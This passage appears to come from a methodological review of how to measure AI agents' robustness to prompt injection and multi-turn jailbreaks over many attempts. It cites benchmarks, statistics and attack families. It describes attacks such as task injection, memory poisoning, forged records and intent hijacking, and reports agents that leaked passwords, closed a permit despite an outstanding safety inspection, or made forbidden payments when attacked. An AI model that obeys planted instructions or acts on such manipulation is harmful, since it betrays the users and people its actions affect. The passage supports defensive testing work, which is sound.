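| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 29% |

Conversation alone does not explain the jump from the first column to the third, because Talokar and colleagues kept the best score from all the plans they ran for each case, while the single request got only one try. But more tries alone do not guarantee a higher score. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack designed for chatbots, scored lower than the single request on all five models even with five plans.

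Cutting the limit from 10 plans to 5 lowered the score by about 7% for the three models that helped most, and by about 13% for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The shorter test therefore overstated resistance more for the more resistant models. The models ranked in the same order at every limit.

The quality of the plans mattered more than their number. With five plans in English against Qwen3-Next, using weaker models as attacker and judges barely changed the score. When a weaker model replaced the strategist too, the score fell from 67.8 to 55.7, a larger drop than halving the number of plans caused.

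Talokar and colleagues also ran the attacks in seven languages, using the same English plans. They compared languages by hazard ratio, the factor by which the chance that the next plan succeeds changes when the attacker switches from English. The attacks worked better in Urdu than in English against Gemini 3 Flash (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.08) and worse in Telugu than in English against Qwen3-Next (0.44 to 0.74). For GPT-5.1, there was no clear difference in any language.

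The language results also show that some cases are harder than others. Against GPT-5.1, the success rate was between 44% and 53% in each language. If the outcomes in the seven languages had been independent, at least one language would have worked in 99% of cases, but the actual figure was 77%. In the other 23%, all of the up to 70 conversations per case failed, which suggests that GPT-5.1 detected some harmful goals however they were worded.

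In the group's tests of defences, a safety instruction in Qwen3-Next's system prompt lowered the score for English attacks by 38.9% with five plans, compared with 3.8% for the PromptGuard filter. Talokar and colleagues report these results only as changes in score, without discovery curves, so readers cannot tell whether the instruction prevented attacks altogether or postponed some of them beyond the fifth plan.

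### Episodes that end without a success

The average number of turns the attacker needed is a misleading summary of a long test if it leaves out the episodes in which the attacker never succeeded. In this invented example, a tester runs the same four cases with and without a defence, for up to 20 turns each.

| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, first success | turn 2 | turn 2 |
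| Case 2, first success | turn 4 | turn 4 |
| Case 3, first success | turn 12 | none by turn 20 |
| Case 4, first success | turn 18 | none by turn 20 |
| Average turns to success, successes only | 9 | 3 |
| Success rate by turn 20 | 100% | 50% |
| Area under the discovery curve | 12 | 9 |

The defence stopped two attacks and made no case worse, yet the average number of turns to a successful attack fell from 9 to 3, as if the attacker now needed a third of the time. This happens because the average no longer includes the slow successes that the defence stopped. The success rate and the area under the curve both correctly show that the defence helped.

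*IterInject* (2026), an attack that rewrites planted text after each failure, reports averages of this kind. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it succeeded in 237 of 248 cases, after 1.62 tries on average. Against GLM-5.1, the average was 6.21 tries, but this covers only the 86 cases that succeeded, not the 162 that failed. A reader who thought it usually takes about six tries to break GLM-5.1 would underrate the model. The paper prints the number of successes beside each average, so the problem is easy to spot. Nasr and colleagues' median of 14 to 37 queries is much less affected, because their search succeeded in at least 95% of scenarios on the models concerned.

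Statisticians call an episode "censored" if it ends before the event of interest, which here is a successful attack. The tester knows that the agent resisted up to that point, but not what would have happened afterwards. Some episodes stop even before the horizon, for example when a program crashes or the money runs out. Suppose a tester starts ten cases, and the attack succeeds at the first attempt in two of them. Four of the other eight then stop for lack of money, and the attack succeeds at the second attempt in one of the remaining four. Counting three successes in ten cases gives a rate of 30%, but this treats the four stopped cases as if the agent had resisted. Leaving them out gives three in six, or 50%.

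The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Talokar and colleagues use, avoids both errors. At each attempt k it takes the number of cases still under attack, n_k, and the number that fall, d_k, and multiplies the shares that survive:

Sur(s) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_s/n_s)

Here the result is 8/10 × 3/4 = 60%, so discovery is 40%. In STING, every unbroken case went through all 10 plans, so the estimator gives the same answer as simple counting. The estimator becomes useful when episodes stop at different times, but it assumes that the episodes that stopped early would have gone like the others. That assumption is false if testers give up whenever an attack is going badly.

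### From four turns to ten

STING mostly varies the number of attempts, while *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of turns within one session. In its scenarios, an attacker model writes messages that press the agent to overstep its authority, and a judge model decides whether the agent did so. In one scenario, an assistant that handles building permits looks up the records and finds that a fire-safety inspection is still outstanding. After two more messages about the approaching deadline, it closes the permit anyway.

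The main test had 1,072 scenarios and a limit of four turns. To find out whether this limit hid later failures, Jia and colleagues ran 180 scenarios, spread over five models, with limits of both four and ten turns. The judge found 78 of the 180 episodes unsafe (43.3%) with the four-turn limit and 89 (49.4%) with the ten-turn limit.

The increase depended heavily on the type of failure. In 35 scenarios about long tasks in which small errors accumulate, the unsafe rate rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. In another 35, about agents that gradually abandon their original objective, it stayed at 62.9% with both limits. In the remaining 110 scenarios, it rose from 30.9% to 35.5%. Jia and colleagues included more scenarios of the first two types because they expected them to respond most to length. If all 16 types of risk in the benchmark had equal weight, the overall rise would be about 5 percentage points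 instead of 6.1.

The result is less certain than it looks, for two reasons. First, Jia and colleagues ran separate episodes for the two limits, so the measured effect of length includes chance differences between runs. A discovery curve taken from single long runs cannot fall, because an attack that has succeeded by turn 4 has also succeeded by turn 10, but with separate runs a scenario can change from unsafe to safe. The test behind their p-value of 0.035 counts only scenarios whose outcome changed, and that value fits 17 that became unsafe with the longer limit and 6 that became safe. Second, the judge's labels matched human labels on 78.1% of the 160 episodes that people labelled from the main test. The rise for accumulated errors looks sounder, since its p-value of 0.031 fits six scenarios that became unsafe and none that became safe.

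Episodes could also end before ten turns if the conversation came to a natural close, so some may have been no longer than before. An evaluation should therefore report both the turn limit and how many turns its episodes actually lasted.

Jia and colleagues examined 170 unsafe episodes and found that the first unsafe step occurred in the first or second turn in 93 of them (54.7%). This is weak evidence in favour of short tests, because the episodes were limited to four turns and could not include failures that begin later.

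### How developers report repeated attempts

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on safety tests from February 2026, gives prompt injection results by number of attempts, according to VentureBeat. When the agent operated a computer's graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

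At a constant 17.8% per attempt, the attacker's success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. The other 192 attempts would have broken nearly all the remaining cases, but about a fifth of all cases held. Differences in difficulty between cases probably explain most of this too. The card also shows why a developer should test each setting separately. A company that uses the model only for coding would learn nothing useful from the computer-use figure, and relying on the coding figure for computer use would be dangerous.

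Later models have lower attack success rates, but they were tested with different numbers of attempts. ThreatCluster's *Claude Opus 5 Achieves 2% Success Rate Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reports a success rate of 2% over 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. If the attacker's chances stayed constant, 2% after 15 attempts would become about 24% after 200. The real figure could be higher or lower, because that assumption may not hold. The difference between the 2% and the 57.1% for Opus 4.6 therefore can't all be credited to the newer model.

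Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded at a rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with a budget of 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, more than 99% of scenarios withstood a persistent attacker. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, the baseline formula gives a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. Readers therefore need to know whether the rate is per scenario or per attempt, as well as the budget. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that its card also has a section on prompt injection in agents.

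The public contest that CAISI helped to analyse involved far more attempts. Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes in more than 271,000 attempts, or about 3%. At roughly 21,000 attempts per model, even Claude Opus 4.5, whose attack success rate was 0.5%, was bound to be broken at least once. Surprisingly, participants broke it in only 13 of the 37 scenarios. Had they spread their attempts evenly, each model would have faced around 560 attempts per scenario, and a constant 0.5% success rate would have broken Claude Opus 4.5 in about 35. Participants chose their own targets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most successful attacks on this model were in a minority of weak scenarios.

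### Choosing a horizon

Testers should first estimate how many attempts an attacker would get in real use, and how many turns in each, before somebody notices, the provider blocks him or the developer changes the model. If Maria's assistant starts a fresh session each morning, the stranger might get only two or three turns per session, but he could make a new attempt every day for months. A test for this assistant should have many attempts with few turns each. An agent that works on one project for weeks without clearing its context needs a test with fewer attempts and many more turns in each.

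The right test length also depends on whether the attacker wants a particular victim. A thief who wants any bank statement can send the same email once to each of 100,000 people who use the same assistant, and a success rate of 0.1% yields 100 victims. The single-attempt rate measures this threat, so the test should use its budget on many different cases. If the thief wants Maria's statement in particular, the discovery curve over many attempts matters more.

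The shape of the success curve for attacks shows whether the test ran long enough. Gemini 4 Argon's curve was still climbing steeply when Kurakin and colleagues' test ended, so the final attack success rate depends on the budget as much as on the model. A curve that has levelled off is more reassuring, but only if the attacker was still trying new attacks. Even then, it is weak evidence about what would happen in a test ten times as long.

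If the log records when each attack first succeeded, one run of 200 attempts also gives the results for 1, 15 and 100 attempts, so testers don't need a separate run for each horizon. The exception is an attacker that knows how many attempts it has. It may save its best ideas for later, in which case the early part of a long run underestimates what it could have done in a short one.

Cost limits how long a test can run. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 500 tries has at most a 10% chance of success, a developer needs 29 episodes of 500 tries without a single success, or 14,500 tries in total. Running single tries instead would save almost nothing, since it would take about 14,200 of them without a success. It would also require assuming that the chance of success never changes from one try to the next, which the long episodes do not. Stopping each episode at its first success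 saves money on weak agents, but not on strong ones, which need the longest tests.

A sensible compromise is to run every case for a moderate number of turns and a random sample from each attack family for many more. Jia and colleagues did something similar with their 180 scenarios, although they ran the sample for only ten turns.

Long tests also need more accurate scoring. If an automatic judge wrongly reports a success in 1% of harmless tries, then over 500 tries it will report a break in 99% of episodes, even if the agent never fails. Talokar and colleagues had people check 260 of their judge's decisions on whether a phase was complete, and 99% of its "complete" decisions were correct. That is good accuracy for up to ten plans, but a test with hundreds of tries needs a program that inspects the outcome directly, or people who check every reported success.

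The large numbers in published evaluations are nearly all numbers of attempts or queries.

| Test | Unit | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Turns in one session | 4 (10 for a sample) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Turns in one session | 5 to 20 |
| Talokar and colleagues | Attempts of up to 10 turns each | 10 |
| Jain and colleagues | Attempts | 15 |
| CAISI | Repeats of the same attack | 25 |
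| Claude Opus 4.6 system card | Attempts | 200 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Queries | 320 |
| Nasr and colleagues | Queries | 800 |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Turns in one session | 500 |

Only the last of these follows a single interaction for hundreds of turns. For agents that keep their context for days, the evidence about attackers who repeatedly start new conversations is therefore much better than the evidence about attackers who stay in the same one.

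## Do longer attacks succeed by learning or by trying more often?

A longer test gives the attacker more tries and more information about how the agent responds. Either can raise the attack success rate (ASR), so a rising discovery curve is not enough to tell which one is responsible. The cause matters when choosing a defence. A provider can hinder an attacker who relies on many tries by limiting their number, but hiding the agent's replies may help more against an attacker who learns from them. If long attacks succeed mainly by learning, tests in which the attacker reads every reply overstate the danger from the stranger who emails Maria, because he sees no replies.

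### How extra tries can look like learning

*AutoAdv* (2025), a program that writes jailbreaks for chatbots, succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five. The paper credits the improvement to the program adapting to the model's replies. But five independent tries at 35% each would succeed at least once in 88% of cases, so an attacker that learned nothing could have done as well. Learning may still have helped, because some requests are harder than others, and independent tries would therefore probably succeed in fewer than 88% of cases.

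*SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues that if a test counts a success at any of N turns, the fair comparison is a single-turn attacker with N attempts. A multi-turn attack that scores lower than this is worse than repeating a single-turn attack. *SEMA-Auto* counts only successes on the last turn, which makes the comparison between attack programs fair. When testing a defence, counting only the last turn would miss real harm, such as when Maria's assistant sends out her bank statement on turn 3 and then refuses on turn 5, the last turn.

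Conversation length can also mislead. *PsychoPass* (2026) analyses 7,525 multi-turn attacks, each of which ended at the first success or after eight turns. Every failed attack therefore lasted eight turns, while the successful ones lasted 3.3 on average. The stopping rule alone makes failed attacks longer, so the difference is not evidence that long conversations make models safer.

Testers can separate the effect of learning from the effect of more tries in several ways. They can erase the attacker's memory of earlier tries while keeping the number of tries the same, or give different attack methods the same number of queries. They can also record a successful attack and replay it unchanged, so that the attacker learns nothing during the replay.

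Comparing attacks at equal budgets requires a common unit, and turns are often a poor one. *TRACE* points out that some attack programs go back and rewrite an earlier turn, so the number of turns does not measure their effort. Others run a fixed number of conversations even after one has succeeded. The number of messages the agent has to answer is a safer unit.

### Security Arena: from one attempt to fifteen

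Jain and colleagues ran several of these controls on their benchmark, Security Arena. In each of its 21 scenarios, the agent has a role, the attacker writes part of what the agent reads, and a program checks the agent's output. In one, the agent decides whether to accept a conference paper, and the attacker writes the author's reply to the reviewers. Eleven scenarios test indirect injection, six test leaks of private data, and the other four cover insecure output, unapproved software packages and hidden instructions.

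Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including themselves, five times in each of 21 scenarios. This made 945 battles of up to 15 attempts each. Only the attacker has access to earlier attempts, and it also receives the scorer's feedback on them.

| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
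| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The last five attempts added 23 successes to the previous 85, so the curve was still rising at the end. Stopping after one attempt would have missed almost all of these successes.

The curve suggests that the attackers learned, but it cannot alone rule out that they succeeded only by trying more often. Zero successes in 315 first attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.95%. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would break 13% of cases, more than the 7.9% and 9.5% that the attackers achieved against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The choice of scenarios also favours late successes, because Jain and colleagues revised them partly so that successful attacks could emerge over several attempts. The jump would probably be a different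 size for tasks chosen in another way.

The abstract of the conference version gives slightly higher figures for 15 attempts, 8.3–19.0%, which correspond to 121 successes instead of 108. The difference of 13 equals the number of battles that stopped early on an event that the later scoring rule does not count as a success.

### Taking away the attacker's history

The history control tests learning directly by comparing attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the agent's replies with attackers that could not. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 attacked each other and themselves in three scenarios, with up to 15 attempts per battle. Attackers with the history won 13 of 36 battles, while those without it won none of 36. If history made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than once in 10,000 such experiments.

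In two of the 13 successes, the agent approved code that the attacker had already repaired, so 11 is a safer count. Only 36 battles were run without history, so the true success rate without it could be as high as 9.6%. Even so, extra attempts alone do not explain these results. The attacker also has to be able to use what it sees. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in 11 of the 13 successes, and GPT-5.4 was the attacker in the other two.

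Some of the benefit of giving an attacker its history may come from more varied attempts rather than from knowledge of the agent. An attacker without history has no access to the agent's replies or to its own earlier texts, so it may produce nearly the same text 15 times. Forcing each text to be different would be a better test of "trying more often", but Jain and colleagues did not test that.

*CoER* breaks the benefit down further by comparing full feedback and no feedback with three other versions of its test, in which the attacker had only part of the information or the wrong history.

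| What the attacker could see | ASR |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.75% |
| Everything except how the agent had reacted | 36.82% |
| History from other tasks in place of its own | 35.97% |
| Everything except its own earlier texts | 35.80% |
| No history and no record of the agent's run | 29.57% |

Full information improved the attacker's result by 9.18 percentage points. Replacing the attacker's history with one from other tasks reduced that gain by only 2.78 points. Each version was run only once, so even that difference could be partly chance. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from something more general than lessons about the current task.

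Even without feedback, *CoER*'s attacker succeeded in almost 30% of cases, while the attackers in Security Arena never did. This is probably because *CoER*'s attacker had been trained earlier and its target ran on a small model. A history control removes only what the attacker learns during the test, so the effect of earlier training remains.

Some attackers also carry lessons from one case to the next. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes one that remembers other cases in the same test and keeps a library of strategies. Together, these memories raised its average ASR by 18–20% over an attacker that remembered only the current case. A tester who wants an attacker without history has to clear these memories as well. Otherwise, the attacker will be better informed in later cases than in early ones.

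*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) points in the same direction as Security Arena. All 13 models tested failed more often when the attacker could see the agent's previous response.

Tries and information can also substitute for each other. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives a lower limit on the number of queries an attacker needs:

N_min = log(1/ε) / I

Here ε is the error rate the attacker will accept, and I is the number of bits of useful information each reply reveals. For an error rate of 1%, the attacker needs about 6.6 bits. That takes at least 665 queries if each reply reveals 0.01 bits, or 14 if each reveals 0.5 bits. In the paper's experiments, showing the attacker the model's reasoning or its word probabilities added about half a bit per query, and the median number of queries for a jailbreak fell from thousands to tens.

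### Replaying the attacks that worked

Jain and colleagues also replayed the series of texts from each of 62 successful battles three times against each of the three models, in fresh sessions. The replays succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%) against the model that the attacker had originally beaten, and in 44 of 372 (11.8%) against the other two.

The first figure shows that most successes were not just luck. An agent's replies vary from run to run, so an attacker with many tries may succeed once with a text that usually fails. If most successes had happened this way, most replays would have failed. Ma and colleagues guard against such luck by scoring each text on several user requests.

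However, a replay does not show how the attacker found the text. An attacker who wrote 15 unrelated texts and happened to include a good one would do as well in the replay as one who learned from 14 failures. Only the history control helps distinguish these two cases.

The second figure implies that a developer who tests one model with attacks saved from another will usually see a low ASR, even if both models are equally weak against attacks written for them. How often attacks transfer also depends on which model they beat first. Texts that had beaten GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while texts that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

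Replays can also test whether the earlier messages in a conversation matter. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks on 14 models, sending either the attacker's last message alone or all of the attacker's messages. People had written the attacks in a contest to steal money from a simulated bank's payment agent. Uchibeke's company develops a payment check that the study also evaluates, but the results here come from models running without it.

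In the three settings that restricted who could receive money, the last messages alone led to 10 forbidden payments, and the full conversations led to 130. One attack family accounted for 112 of the 130, and nearly all of those 112 relied on a forged record that made it seem as if the agent had already checked the recipient. In all the other families combined, the number rose only from 9 to 18. An average over families would have hidden this difference. Even the rise from 9 to 18 may not be due to the earlier messages, because a full conversation also gives the model several chances to make a forbidden payment.

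### Where the extra attempts succeed

More attempts help only if the agent has a weakness to find, and the three models in Security Arena have different ones. In one scenario, a coding assistant has another user's password in its context. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked it in 9 of 15 battles, and the other two models in 1 of 15 each. In the conference-paper scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the paper on the strength of forged review scores in 8 of 15 battles, and the others never did. Jain and colleagues repeated both scenarios with 60 battles per model, and the pattern held:

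| Scenario | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked password | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Forged review scores | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

A defence can remove one of these weaknesses without affecting the other. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the agent's instructions, telling it to trust the original material over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270 battles. In the conference-paper scenario, they fell from 13 to 0 out of 45, but password leaks stayed at 18 out of 45.

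Success also depended on the attacking model, with Claude Opus 4.6 winning 16.8% of its battles and GPT-5.4 winning 5.4%. Using all three attackers uncovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful texts as the best single attacker, but it took three times as many battles, so the comparison does not show whether the gain came from the variety of attackers or the extra tries.

In a separate competition, participants wrote their own harnesses, the programs that build a model's prompts, manage its memory and read its output. All the harnesses used gpt-oss-20b, with at most ten attempts per battle. The ASR ranged from 5.7% against the best defending harness to 32.2% against the worst, a spread of 26.5 percentage points, or 23.7 without two harnesses that often crashed. Knowing only which model an agent uses therefore tells you little about how secure it is.

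The main test ran only five battles for each combination of scenario, attacker and defender, so even zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of 43%. Jain and colleagues chose the scenarios for their larger follow-ups after seeing the first results. The models in the main test also had no real tools, so the scorer judged only what they wrote. In one scenario, it counted an attack as successful if the agent wrote the attacker's account number in a list of tasks, even if the task was to investigate the transfer.

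A broader scoring rule, which searches the agent's whole output for protected information, counts 152 successes instead of 108. It also reverses the order of two models, with an ASR of 15.2% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 10.8% against GPT-5.4.

### Budget and judge in multi-turn jailbreaks

Published multi-turn attacks often differ in number of tries, strategy and definition of success all at once. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates five jailbreak methods into their elements to see what each contributes. These methods target chatbots without tools, but tests of agents mix the same elements.

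Each method first ran with its original settings and its own judge, for up to 50 exchanges with the model. Zhang and colleagues then limited all five methods to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they required three different judges to agree that an attack had succeeded. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) against GPT-5 on 159 harmful requests.

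| Method | Original settings | Limited exchanges | Three judges agree | Both controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Under equal conditions, Crescendo rises from last place to second, and CoA falls from first to third. CoA and X-Teaming depended heavily on extra exchanges, while most of FITD's apparent success came from a lenient judge. A developer who used the original figures to choose an attack to test a defence would have picked CoA, although X-Teaming was more than twice as successful under equal conditions.

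Zhang and colleagues then swapped individual parts between methods and found that the part that writes the messages made the most difference. The two methods that did best under both controls, X-Teaming and Crescendo, write each message after seeing the model's last reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. This fits the idea that feedback helps, but the methods also differ in other ways.

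### Are multi-turn attacks just repeated single-turn attacks?

The AutoAdv figures fit the sceptical view that a multi-turn jailbreak is little more than a single-turn jailbreak that gets several chances. Another result, from Zhang and colleagues, supports this view less than it first seems to. They ran Crescendo repeatedly with a single strategy and enough randomness to make each conversation different. After several runs, it did about as well as X-Teaming, which used a new strategy each time. This shows that attackers may not need a list of strategies. But the attacker reacted to the model's replies in every run, so the result does not show that attackers can do without feedback.

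*M2S* (2025) condensed recorded multi-turn jailbreaks into single messages, which often worked as well as the original conversations or better. The target model therefore doesn't always have to go through the conversation for the attack to work. However, the attacker may still have needed a conversation to learn what to put in the condensed message.

The history control in Security Arena is the strongest evidence against the sceptical view, because both groups of attackers had 15 attempts and only those with history succeeded. The answer may depend on how often a first try works, which would help reconcile the two sides. When it works 35% of the time, repetition alone soon produces a high success rate and leaves little for learning to add. When first tries almost never work, as with the three models in Security Arena, an attacker gains little by repeating them and has to find a better attack.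 As models become more resistant to ready-made attacks, learning should account for a larger share of the remaining successes.

Evaluators can check this for their own agent by rerunning the attacker without history, with the same number of queries and an instruction to vary its texts. If the success curves from the two runs are close, the attacker mostly benefits from extra tries.

### Fresh sessions and persistent sessions

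In all the Security Arena results so far, the agent kept no memory of earlier attempts. To test the effect of memory, Jain and colleagues ran another 216 battles in three scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker. They varied whether the agent kept the conversation between attempts and whether the attacker's instructions assumed that it did.

| | Agent forgets | Agent remembers |
|---|---|---|
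| Instructions assume the agent forgets | 57.4% (31 of 54) | 31.5% (17 of 54) |
| Instructions assume the agent remembers | 3.7% (2 of 54) | 14.8% (8 of 54) |

With the attacker's instructions unchanged, memory cut the attack success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. Of the 14 fewer successes, 12 came from one scenario, in which the agent draws up a task list from a meeting transcript. Password leaks hardly changed, falling from 13 to 11 in 18 battles, and successes in the conference-paper scenario stayed at 5. These results therefore don't show that memory generally protects agents.

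The lower row even shows the opposite pattern, with more successes against the agent that remembered, though the numbers are too small to be sure. Both the agent's memory and the attacker's instructions differ between the 57.4% and 14.8% results, so the drop cannot be attributed to memory alone. A real attacker would use whichever instructions work best, so 31.5% is the more relevant figure for an agent that remembers, even though the attacker in that test had a false idea of how the agent worked.

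When every attempt starts in a fresh session, the test measures whether an attacker who keeps trying will eventually find a text that works. A persistent-session test instead measures how the agent behaves as messages accumulate. An early suspicious message could make the agent more cautious, but a false record planted on Monday could make a theft on Friday look routine.

Results from one setting cannot replace results from the other, because some defences can work in only one. For example, a filter that looks for repeated attempts within a conversation has nothing to detect if the attacker starts a new session for each attempt. A developer whose product allows both kinds of attack needs to run both tests, and to give the attacker instructions suited to each.

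## Which attack families should the test contain?

A filter for incoming mail might stop every planted instruction that would immediately make the agent commit a theft, but do nothing to stop a customer from talking the agent into the same theft. The attack success rate (ASR) against a defence therefore depends on which kinds of attack the tester included and how many of each.

### Channel, timing and goal

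An attack family's entry channel is the route the attacker's text takes to the model. It can be the user's own messages, a document the agent looks up, the output of a tool, the agent's memory, or another agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes how attackers can register fake agents or forge messages between real ones. *AgentLeak* (2026), a privacy benchmark for multi-agent systems, contains 32 classes of attack. Its largest family, with eight classes, exploits the trust that agents place in one another.

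An immediate attack takes effect as soon as the agent reads the text. A delayed attack is stored, for example in the agent's notes, and takes effect later. A gradual attack is spread across several messages or documents, none of which would be enough alone.

The attacker's goal determines which actions could reveal the attack. A rule against outgoing mail would stop someone from stealing Maria's bank statement, but it wouldn't stop a supplier from getting her assistant to recommend his more expensive product.

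Combining these categories soon produces more families than anyone can test well. *AgentDoG2* (2026) introduces ManipulationArena, a benchmark that pairs seven attack strategies with six channels, giving 42 possible combinations. According to the paper, AgentDojo covers one channel and AgentLAB covers three. ManipulationArena's 888 cases come from only 30 user tasks, so many are closely related. The benchmark also includes only attack plans that had already worked in a trial run, so it is better suited to comparing defences than to estimating how often attacks succeed.

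### What each family tests

| Family | Entry channel | Timing | What the defence has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot injection | Tool output or document | Immediate | Stop planted text from acting as an instruction |
| Task injection | Tool output, in several places | Gradual | Notice when plausible steps lead away from the user's task |
| Objective drifting | Tool output | Gradual | Keep to the user's priorities when the data argue for others |
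| Memory poisoning | Documents or tool output, then memory | Delayed | Control what the agent stores and how it uses it later |
| Intent hijacking | User | Gradual | Recognise a harmful request behind a pretext |
| Tool chaining | User | Gradual | Judge what a series of actions adds up to |
| Agent-to-agent attack | Another agent | Any | Check whether the sender may give instructions |

In one-shot injection, the planted text states the attacker's goal outright, and that goal is often unrelated to the user's request. A filter can check for this mismatch. Task injection hides the mismatch by linking the attacker's goal to the user's task through intermediate steps, such as an extra search that seems useful. A filter trained to detect blunt commands may miss these texts.

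Objective drifting may not require any forbidden action. In one case from Jiang and colleagues, a shopping agent has instructions to keep costs low, but slanted product descriptions lead it to buy a T-shirt for $49.99 instead of $13.71. The user did ask for a T-shirt, so a rule about which tools the agent may use would not block the purchase.

Memory poisoning delays the effect of an attack. By the time the agent acts, any new mail may be harmless, and a filter that scans only new mail will then find nothing.

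If the attacker is the user, a defence that separates the user's request from outside data doesn't help, because it treats the attacker's messages as trusted. In intent hijacking, the attacker uses a persona and a cover story to make a harmful request look legitimate. In tool chaining, the attacker asks for a series of ordinary actions that do harm only in combination, so a checker that examines one tool call at a time may approve them all.

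Attacks from another agent test whether a defence covers the messages that agents send each other, which a filter on mail and web pages does not check.

*CAITLYN* (2026) shows that defences designed around one attack family can fail against others. Language models wrote defences based on failures from a single family, and these left four of the benchmark's nine families partly or fully unblocked.

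### AgentLAB: five families on six models

The AgentLAB benchmark (Jiang et al., February 2026) has 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. It covers the five multi-step families in the table that don't involve a second agent. For each case, a planner model writes an attack plan, an attacker model carries it out and revises it after seeing the agent's behaviour, and a judge model checks whether the attack worked. The table gives the ASR in per cent, with each family's turn limit in brackets.

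| Agent's model | Task injection (5) | Objective drifting (15) | Memory poisoning (12) | Intent hijacking (7) | Tool chaining (20) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 48.0 | 78.1 | 96.3 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 79.2 | 63.3 | 74.0 | 94.1 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1 | 86.6 | 67.4 | 34.6 | 53.3 | 90.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5 | 73.7 | 51.3 | 59.8 | 94.6 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 46.2 | 95.9 | 53.7 |
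| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 38.8 | 27.2 | 73.3 | 28.9 |

The last column weights every family equally, which gives 60.2% for GPT-5.1. The paper prints 69.9%, which is the average of the four families other than task injection. Leaving out that one family makes the model look almost ten percentage points more vulnerable.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the absolute attack success rates are out of date. The differences between attack families are more useful. GPT-5.1 resisted task injection better than Gemini 3 Flash but was far more vulnerable to objective drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in every family except memory poisoning, where Llama-3.1 did slightly better.

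Comparisons between columns need care because the turn limits differ. Successful attacks on Qwen-3 took an average of 4.6 turns for intent hijacking and 8.5 for tool chaining. But intent hijacking attacks could last at most seven turns, so the lower average doesn't prove that they are faster.

Jiang and colleagues also compared task injection with AgentDojo's standard template, a one-shot attack. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% with the template to 21.5% with task injection on GPT-5.1, from 62.5% to 79.9% on GPT-4o, and from 50.7% to 86.8% on Llama. It barely changed on Gemini 3 Flash (41.0% to 43.1%) and stayed at 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who used only the template would have thought GPT-5.1 nearly as safe as Claude. But task injection differed from the template in more than length. It also had up to five rounds of rewriting and access to the agent's reasoning, while the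 template was a fixed text, so the gap cannot be attributed to the number of turns alone.

The paper finds that the ASR for intent hijacking and task injection rises with the turn limit on both GPT-4o and Qwen-3. Task injection reaches about 80% at a limit of five turns on GPT-4o, and levels off at about 90% by three turns on Qwen-3. Allowing more rounds of rewriting also raises the ASR, but more slowly than allowing more turns.

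### The same families in another field

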